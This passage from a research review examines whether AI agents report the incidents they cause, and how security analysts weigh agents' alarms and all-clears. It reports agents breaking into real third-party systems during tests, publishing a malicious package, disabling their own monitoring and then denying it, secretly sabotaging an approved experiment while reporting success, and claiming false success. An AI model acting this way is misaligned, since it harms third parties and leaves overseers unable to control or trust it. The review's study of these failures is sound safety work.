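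Smaller studies have found the same behaviour outside such tests. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten cases in which agents in a working system claimed to have fixed a fault, and four of the claims failed. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote a report that stated three false claims, including one about what a program did, in the same tone as its accurate figures. When the researcher challenged it, the model called them "statements I invented to sound complete". The source files confirmed that the claims were false, but the explanation for them is only the model's own account.

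### Trusting a tool that says all is well

An agent can also pass on a false all-clear from a security tool. Many agents read the output of such tools, which may wrongly report that a file or a machine is safe.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models handle such errors when auditing code. They used pairs of vulnerable and fixed versions of functions from real programs, and gave the model each function with notes from a scanning tool. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The model could detect either kind of error by reading the code.

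False assurances harmed accuracy much more than false alarms did. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances. Detection fell by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. They even raised deepseek-chat's score at recognising fixed functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

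Agents may say all is well because they accept reassuring claims without checking them. When deepseek-chat read in a note that a check was missing, it usually looked for the check, and it disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers. When it read that a check was present, it tended to repeat this as fact, and it disputed the false assurance in only 28%. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it separately to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could recognise most of the false assurances when it tried. Some of the gap may also arise because proving that a check is absent means reading the whole function, whereas one line can prove that it is present.

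The direction of this error is unfortunate for a first reporter. An agent will probably investigate a false report of infection and find the mistake, but it may stop looking if an antivirus program reports that the machine is clean because an intruder has disabled its updates. Liu and Gao didn't test this situation, though. Their 11 models judged isolated functions written in C or C++, the false notes were artificial, and all the models came from four Chinese developers. One model, Kimi K2.6, was swayed by neither kind of false note, largely because it called almost everything vulnerable.

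Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify improved accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain shrank to about 8 points on new ones and was no longer statistically significant. It worked better to verify each claim in a separate call and then show the auditing model which claims the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The rate for qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance.

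## Will an agent report an incident it caused itself?

An agent that causes an incident is well placed to report it, but first it has to recognise that something has gone wrong. An agent that thinks it had permission, or that its target was part of a test, will see nothing to report. An agent that does recognise the problem may still not report it, because its training rewarded it for looking successful or because it has no way to contact anyone.

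The four break-ins that Anthropic's models carried out during cybersecurity tests provide unusually detailed evidence of how agents describe their own incidents. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, with no messages from a human. Anthropic later cut the transcripts off at various points, inserted a question and recorded the model's answer. These answers approximate what the model would have told an operator who interrupted the run.

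### Answers that changed with the question

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and real machines installed it. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share dropped to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package. An operator who first asked at that point would almost certainly have been wrongly told that no real systems were at risk.

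The model's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large, but thinks the model may suppress such concerns when communicating with humans. The wording may explain some of the difference, because Anthropic found that rephrasing a question often changed the answer.

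Pressing the model didn't help much. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and said its environment was certainly simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% when challenged, although it had seen no new evidence.

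Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. When asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that its own access to the system was authorised. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it didn't have permission.

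It may therefore help to ask an agent what its conclusion is based on, but this doesn't always work. When Anthropic asked an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 what gave it the authority to access its targets, the model always replied that the exercise did.

### Did the models act on what they said they believed?

Anthropic's first account accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later corrected that account, based partly on resampling, which means editing a transcript, running the model again from that point and seeing whether it behaves differently.

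Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system. Separate copies that saw its tool outputs one at a time attributed 79% of them to real systems, but during the incident Mythos 5 clearly made that attribution in only 1% of its actions.

Changing the model's stated beliefs had little effect on its actions. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, Anthropic added evidence that the network was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the network might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, as it had before.

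A blunter message did change the model's behaviour. When a tool output stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model's belief about the host therefore had some effect, but the model seems to have needed near certainty to abandon its plan.

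Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of the unedited reruns, and the rate was similar, at 67%, when Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading of public pages, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

Anthropic also used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools' output gave some indication that the environment was real. These tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts. It still puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

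Operators can prevent some of this confusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than state, as these prompts did, that the model has no access. That instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, so an agent that detects internet access can recognize it as something to report.

### The model that stopped

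Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to conceal evidence or evade oversight. The models' explanations were unreliable, but records of their actions survived, so investigators could reconstruct what happened.

An internal research model also stopped an attack on its own. The test environment had shut down its target machine on schedule, and the model searched for the target on the internet. It decided that it was inside a replica of the internet and broke into an unrelated system. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

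This was probably lucky, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. It never backed off when the company name was invented, so the evidence of a real victim made some difference. The agent had recognised the incident, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention it trying to tell a person. Nobody was reading the agent's conclusion, and Anthropic learned of the break-in only from its later search.

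When asked whether it had been biased in judging its environment, the research model conceded at least part of the point in every answer and all of it in 60%. Given the Mythos 5 transcript and a similar question, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged bias in nearly all their answers, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5 itself. But they were judging another model's conduct, which may be easier than admitting their own mistakes.

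### An abort command that failed

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop before it harmed anyone. During its exercise in January 2026, it accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It recognised that it couldn't complete the task and used a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software running the test. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

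The agent was unable to stop, so it looked for other ways to reach the target, got onto the internet and broke into a third party's machine. It collected passwords, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information before it used up its token budget.

The model first tried to abort before the break-in, so a working abort command would probably have prevented it. Operators would have seen only a message that a target was unreachable, which sounds like a trivial fault. They should therefore read an agent's requests to stop, even those that don't mention security.

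An experiment with the internal research model supports this. Anthropic added instructions saying the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. From the point where the model discovered that its target was down, it quit in every run within four turns. From the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit in only 40% of runs within ten turns. The model much more readily reported a machine that was down than acted on an uncertain suspicion, so the option to quit is most useful if the agent can take it early.

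Stopping and reporting need separate checks, because an agent may stop without anyone finding out why, or send a report and carry on. When testers ask a model to probe its own sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in), Anthropic recommends telling it to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic's new automatic monitor for sandbox escapes blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The Opus 4.6 case suggests also testing the agent's stop command before each run and confirming that a person receives the message.

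### Incidents during ordinary work

Agents have also given false accounts of incidents in everyday software work. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites the case as an example of an agent lying when its user questioned it. Whether or not the agent meant to deceive, its answer could not be relied on without checking the database.

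In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened the monitoring of their work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent making a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching Slack history, and took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent, migrating a program, removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version. It then told the user that it hadn't removed the monitoring.

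Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The false denial is harder to explain as ignorance because the agent had already thought about the monitor. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the incidents occurred in internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't class them among its most severe. They are still worrying for a SOC, since an agent that switches off an alert removes another way for the incident to be reported.

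METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. OpenAI's October incidents make that conclusion somewhat less reassuring. METR also cautions that companies may have missed worse cases or kept them private.

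Simulations can show how often agents leave their own actions out of a report. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent at a fictional AI laboratory objected to an experiment that its team had approved. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that it would have no effect, then posted a status report that the experiment had completed successfully. The report included only routine operational details and omitted the alteration. The agent admitted the change after the project lead asked whether the report had left out any local changes.

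Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs and openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Several models often interfered without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. These figures don't reliably show how the models compare in general, because the researchers developed the scenario partly by testing Gemini, and because Gemini often remarked that it might be in a test. However, they show that an agent can exceed its authority and still report it.

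### Failing to notice and failing to tell

An agent may stay silent because it hasn't noticed a problem. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested whether agents' own checks detected their failures. In a task of adjusting computing capacity to demand, the coding agent Codex failed 46 times, and its checks missed 37 failures that it could repair when asked to. Results varied widely between tasks. In Craftax, a survival game, the agents' checks missed only 10% of failures.

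Better agents don't necessarily admit more failures. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one, based on qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 and never declared failure. Going by the published totals, it claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. *CURA* concludes that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but a comparison of two agents with different training can't establish that. The result does show that an operator can't assume a replacement agent will admit failure because the old one did.

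In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour during tasks. Some tasks were maths or science questions with a planted hint, and others asked for advice and included a personal detail that might bias the answer. They used GPT-5 to read each session and judge whether the model should have reported itself.

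When using the reporting tool was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted a report. When it was compulsory, the number of reports rose to about 87% of the number of warranted cases, and when the models believed their evaluation depended on using the tool, it rose to 147%. The extra reports concerned minor or harmless behaviour, and the models never reported a high-severity case.

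The agents also preferred lenient reviewers. When they could choose between an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human monitor, they mostly chose the AI or the junior human and almost never the lead. An operator who gives an agent several places to report should therefore ensure that reports to the most lenient reviewer still reach someone who can act on them.

Golchin and Wetter attribute the low rates to unwillingness, since the models are proficient with tools. But a model may not detect that a hint has influenced it, which could explain some of the missing reports. Golchin and Wetter tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6, and none of the cases was a security incident.

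### Can training make agents confess?

Some training discourages agents from admitting failure. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it earned reward only for accepting failure. The other skipped these tasks and lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it more usable and tests showed only a small difference in behaviour. It now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct.

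Rewarding honesty directly can also go wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. If an agent hedged every statement in an incident report, the report would be almost as useless as if the agent had admitted nothing.

OpenAI has tried rewarding a model's admissions separately from its work. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and then, when asked, writes a separate confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission can't reduce the reward for the original answer. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, in a passage quoted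 by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

In OpenAI tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of runs. That is a percentage of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well, so the rate of failure to confess is higher among the runs in which it misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of runs, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

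Li and colleagues used a simpler method, training GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They later gave the model long tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret. When asked directly, the trained model almost always admitted having a secret objective, while the original model always denied it. False admissions occurred in at most 1% of cases.

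The trained model admitted what its instructions were, whether or not it had carried them out, which is quite different from reporting an incident. Questions about harm also worked less well than questions about hidden objectives. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the training also led to more factual mistakes on similar questions.

Both methods require someone to ask the agent. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) instead trained agents to call a reporting tool while misbehaving. This cut GPT-4.1's rate of successful, undetected misconduct from 56% to 6%, with almost no false reports. Deliberate attempts to defeat the training could still weaken it, and it worked best alongside an outside monitor.

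These methods seem most promising for agents that know they are breaking a rule. OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess, it had almost always been confused by its instructions or hadn't realised its mistake. The agents in the real incidents often didn't realise they were breaking a rule either. Opus 4.7 thought it had authorisation, and OpenAI's coding agents thought their instructions allowed them to weaken the monitoring. An agent trained to confess might have answered the user's question about the monitor truthfully, but it might still have seen no reason to mention the change unprompted.

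### Do agents report other agents?

Agents can report other agents when that is their job. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviews tens of millions of interactions by OpenAI's internal coding agents and flags those that depart from what users wanted or violate company policy.

There is much less evidence about agents that come across another agent's misconduct while doing something else, and it isn't encouraging. METR (2026) independently investigated the attack on Hugging Face and describes how agents found the unsanctioned message board and joined in. In AISI's tests, later agents used the accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. Opus 4.7 found signs that others had already entered the company's system, including a user account apparently created for a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects other AI agents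 left these signs. The model continued its own attack, and Anthropic mentions no attempt to warn anyone.

All these agents were working on tasks that gave them a reason to join in or carry on, so their behavior may be weak evidence of how an agent doing unrelated work would act. Agents can raise an alarm about somebody else. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors a misleading notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud. It told the company's lawyer and later warned the investors not to rely on the notice, even though the founder had ordered it to stop.

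None of these cases shows how often agents report incidents. To measure that, a tester could leave traces of another agent's break-in where an agent would find them while working, give that agent a simple way to contact a person, and count how often it reports them.

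## How do people respond to an agent's alarms and all-clears?

A false all-clear does most harm when the analyst who reads it stops looking, and a true alarm is useless if she ignores it. *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) distinguishes two responses to warning systems. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it doesn't. If an agent reports an intruder in an accountant's account and the analyst phones the accountant, the analyst is complying. If she leaves the day's login records unread because the agent raised no alarm, she is relying.

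False alarms mainly reduce compliance. An analyst who has phoned twenty colleagues about harmless logins will probably be slower to phone the next one. Misses mainly reduce reliance, because somebody who discovers an attack the system missed starts checking the records herself. SOC analysts seldom learn about misses, so their compliance may fall while their reliance stays higher than the agent's performance justifies.

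People's responses to alarms (compliance) and to silence (reliance) aren't fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect automatic aid helped them watch for system faults. When the aid tended to miss faults, only reliance seemed to fall. When it tended to raise false alarms, both compliance and reliance fell, and overall performance suffered more than when it missed faults. This is probably because people who hear many false alarms stop trusting the whole system, including its silence.

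These experiments used simple alarms that signaled an all-clear only by staying silent. An agent can explain why a login is harmless, and people may rely on that explanation more than on silence.

### Can a poor aid be worse than none?

People often keep relying on an aid that is wrong so often that they would do better without it. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined the results of 20 studies and found that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when it was right less than about 70% of the time. Reliability affected performance most when people were busy, apparently because they kept depending on a poor aid to save attention for other work.

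Wickens and Dixon's 70% threshold refers to how often an aid's diagnosis is right, whether or not it reports a fault. The share of alarms that are true is a different measure, and it can be much lower in SOCs. For example, The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that only 5.8% of AI-related alerts were genuine risks. The agent in the running example is right on 98.8% of alerts, far above the threshold, although only 0.8% of its alarms are true.

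The estimate is a poor standard for a SOC agent because it is an average over laboratory tasks in which faults were far more common than attacks are in an alert queue. An operator can't use it to predict how many false alarms analysts will tolerate. The finding about workload probably applies better to SOCs, since analysts there are usually busy.

In a 2026 survey of 536 security professionals by the training organisation SANS, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026). Respondents were comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack was real. The SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that, as they delegated more to language models, they worried less about false alarms and more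 about people missing attacks because they relied on the model.

### When an agent tells analysts that an attack is safe

A trial at Microsoft supports that worry. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the company's agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or money). Each of 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft judged 25 emails, and their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy. A control group of 52 worked alone, 56 saw the agent's verdict and could read its explanation, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an agent was involved.

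The agent had judged all 93 of the original emails correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. He took attack emails, changed the verdict to harmless and attached an explanation suited to a similar harmless email. He also created false alarms, and each analyst's queue contained one mistake of each kind.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' response | With the agent | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
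| Attack, correctly reported | Reported an attack | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, false alarm | Reported an attack | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, false all-clear | Cleared it | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the false all-clear missed the attack nearly three times as often as those working alone (about 26 of 56, compared with about 9 of 52). With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points.

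Going by the rates in the table, analysts with the agent missed an average of 0.94 of the five attacks in their queue, only slightly more than the 0.89 missed by those without it. The agent's correct alarms seem to have helped a little, which offset most of the harm from its false all-clear. The agent also saved each analyst about four false alarms.

Agreeing with the agent was reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, which was true of these queues. Suppose an analyst read an email that the agent had cleared and thought it looked like phishing. Analysts working alone suspected about 83% of the attacks in question, but also about 35% of the harmless emails, so her suspicion would raise the chance of an attack only from 5% to about 11%. The trial awarded four points for catching an attack and one for clearing a harmless email, so reporting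 an attack would improve her expected score only if the chance was above 20%. She would need stronger evidence than a vague suspicion, such as an obvious sign of fraud, to justify overruling the agent. In a real company, a missed attack may cost thousands of times as much as a needless check, so the same suspicion could be well worth following up.

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono defends this by arguing that reviewing those emails adds little, because analysts will probably agree with the agent anyway. In his data, however, analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared. If an agent misses one attack in five, as in these queues, having analysts check its all-clears would raise the share of attacks caught from about 70% to 81%, but they would have to read all 25 emails instead of five. Checking every all-clear is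 impractical when one alert in 10,000 is real, but it could be worthwhile during a known break-in, when a false all-clear is more likely and more harmful.

The trial has several weaknesses. An agent's real mistakes probably occur on harder emails, which analysts working alone would also miss more often. The false all-clear always came after the emails the agent had marked as attacks, but the control group saw its emails in random order, so the order may explain some of the difference. Judging a single email is also simpler than investigating a login across several logs.

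Bono found that analysts didn't automatically accept the agent's alarms. They wrongly confirmed 54% of the false ones, compared with the 48% of the same emails that analysts working alone mistook for attacks. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of the alarms as large as 20 percentage points.

### Speed, accuracy and who paid for the tests

In the same trial, analysts worked much faster with the agent. On the original emails, they found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without it. When there were more attacks and the agent made mistakes, they found about three times as many per minute as those without it. Both figures assume that the analysts read only the emails the agent marked as malicious, and this accounts for 83% of the gain. When the agent made no mistakes, it raised the share of attacks that analysts caught from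 79% to 88%. Microsoft, which sells the agent, employed the researcher.

A second favourable result also comes from a vendor's product. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), which the industry body Cloud Security Alliance produced with Dropzone AI, found that analysts using Dropzone's software investigated simulated alerts faster and more accurately than those without it. More than 140 analysts took part, according to Williams's *AI tools boost speed & accuracy for security analysts in SOCs* (2025). The vendors' commercial interest doesn't make these results wrong, and an agent that is usually right should help. But average performance can improve even while misses rise sharply on the few alerts that the agent gets wrong, as happened in Microsoft's trial.

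*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafted verdicts in a working security operations center. It flatly disagreed with the analysts on seven tickets, each time calling the activity malicious when the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of these was a clear error by the companion. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that reveals a machine's public network address. A rule raised an alert because password-stealing malware also uses such services, and the alert linked to a page about one such program as background. Nothing connected that program with this computer, but the companion misread the reference. On another ticket, the companion cited a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in its tools' output, and an analyst caught the fabrication.

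These analysts were clearly willing to reject an alarm, but they never overruled an all-clear outright. The companion may have missed nothing, or the analysts may have accepted its misses. Comparing their verdicts with the companion's can't show which, because a miss that both made would count as agreement.

### Are experts less easily misled?

Experts seem harder to mislead on work they know well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. It found that automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice over one's own judgment, was weaker or absent when experts did familiar tasks. But results differed across the studies on how much expertise protects against this bias.

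*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's advice affected the judgment of 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates visible. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate after seeing wrong advice. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Time limits didn't make these reversals more common, but they made the resulting errors larger. An analyst rushing through many alarms might likewise rely more on the agent when its mistakes matter most.

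Training may help as well. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a hypothetical target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets had studied military uses of AI, but they differed from the public in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

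Microsoft's participants were professionals too, and a false all-clear still misled many of them. Bono found that analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than the others, probably because junior staff handle more phishing reports. Recent practice at a particular task may therefore matter more than years in the profession.

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct all-clear. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment.

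### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

Operators also have to deal with people acting on an alarm that someone else has already found false. This happened outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. The school's cameras sent video to Omnilert, an AI system that looks for guns. Omnilert is an image detector rather than an agent, but people reviewed its alarms and passed them on much as they would in a security operations center.

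At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert flagged a student, Taki Allen, who had been eating Doritos while he waited for a lift home. School safety staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, who didn't know it had been cancelled, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. Armed police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on Allen. According to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), they made four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

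Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

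Omnilert's system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The principal still acted on this one, although such a record might be expected to make people ignore alerts, perhaps because few people would want to risk ignoring a real gun. The principal may also have seen only a small share of the alerts, since the system covered every school in the district.

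The cancellation failed because it didn't reach everyone the alarm had reached, including people who heard the alarm second-hand. The officers who came to the school were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which no longer showed that it had started as a machine's alert. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing.

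The same failure could easily occur in a company. Suppose an agent pages five people about the accountant's login, and one of them phones the bank to freeze payments. If an analyst then closes the alert in the SOC's queue, the bank won't know. Whoever is authorized to cancel an alarm needs a record of who received it and whom they told. Marking the original alert as cancelled would also help, so that anyone still reading it sees the change.

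### Which remedies have researchers tested?

One remedy for overreliance on AI is to have people decide before they see its verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 online participants chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some got the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to think first, for example by making their own choice before the suggestion appeared. Making people think first reduced how often they followed wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate the problem, and participants rated the most effective designs lowest.

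The pathologists and cadets had also given their own answers first, and some still changed correct answers to wrong ones. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much answering first helped.

An AI could instead withhold its prediction when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. In cases the AI got wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. That fell to 50% when they saw the wrong prediction, and recovered only to 55% when the AI withheld it. Unnecessary treatment returned almost to its original level, so most of the remaining loss came from patients who needed treatment and didn't get it. The clinicians may have taken the AI's silence as mildly reassuring. An agent that can't reach a verdict on the accountant's login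 should therefore say so.

Explanations have had mixed results. In the studies Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, showing people evidence against a recommendation sometimes made them consider it for longer and sometimes only added to their mental workload. Descriptions of a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others.

There is little evidence on which of these remedies would work in a SOC. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have measured how the design of trust signals affects analysts' decisions. An operator could test this by adapting Bono's method. The operator would take attacks that the agent had caught in past exercises, change some of the agent's verdicts to all-clears, and mix these cases into the analysts' training. Half the analysts would see the agent's verdict at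 once, and half only after recording their own. If the second group caught many more of the attacks, the extra time might be justified for the alerts where a miss would do the most harm.

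## What counts as independent confirmation of an agent's report?

When an agent reports that an intruder is using the accountant's account, an analyst can check a second source before acting. Evidence from that source that matches the report is useful only if it would probably not have matched a false report. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance of seeing the evidence if the report is true by the chance of seeing it if the report is false. A ratio above 1 supports the report, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

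Suppose the analyst phones the accountant, who denies having signed in. In past cases, account owners denied signing in in 95% of real intrusions and mistook the thief's login for their own in the other 5%. They also denied it in 1.9% of the agent's false alarms, for example because a phone had reconnected to the mail server without its owner noticing. A denial is therefore 50 times as likely in a real intrusion as in a false alarm (95 divided by 1.9). After the agent's alarm alone, the odds of an intrusion were 97 to 11,999, or a chance of 0.8%. The denial multiplies the odds by 50, to 4,850 to 11,999, or a chance of about 29%.

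The alarm is still more likely to be false than true. Another source with a ratio of 50 would raise the chance of an intrusion to about 95%, provided its errors were unrelated to those of the agent and the accountant. If the accountant instead remembers signing in, the chance falls to about one in 2,400, because owners give that answer in 5% of intrusions and 98.1% of false alarms, a ratio of about 0.05.

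### When both sources make the same mistake

An operator can badly overestimate a ratio by measuring it on ordinary activity instead of on the agent's false alarms. Suppose a rule about unfamiliar countries fires on 97% of intrusions and 1.94% of ordinary logins, which also gives a ratio of 50. If many of the agent's false alarms concern travelling employees, the rule might fire on 80% of the false alarms. Its ratio as a second source would then be 97 divided by 80, or about 1.2, which would raise the chance of an intrusion only from 0.8% to about 1%.

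Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a voting mechanism picks the majority's output. The method assumes that programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simulated missile-defence problem from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

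The students could make related mistakes without copying one another because some inputs were harder to handle than others. Critics argued that better development practices would make failures independent, and Knight and Leveson replied that this claim needed experimental proof. Security logs also contain hard inputs, such as a legitimate login that looks exactly like one made with stolen credentials.

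### Does a second model's agreement count?

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

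In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same accuracy. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

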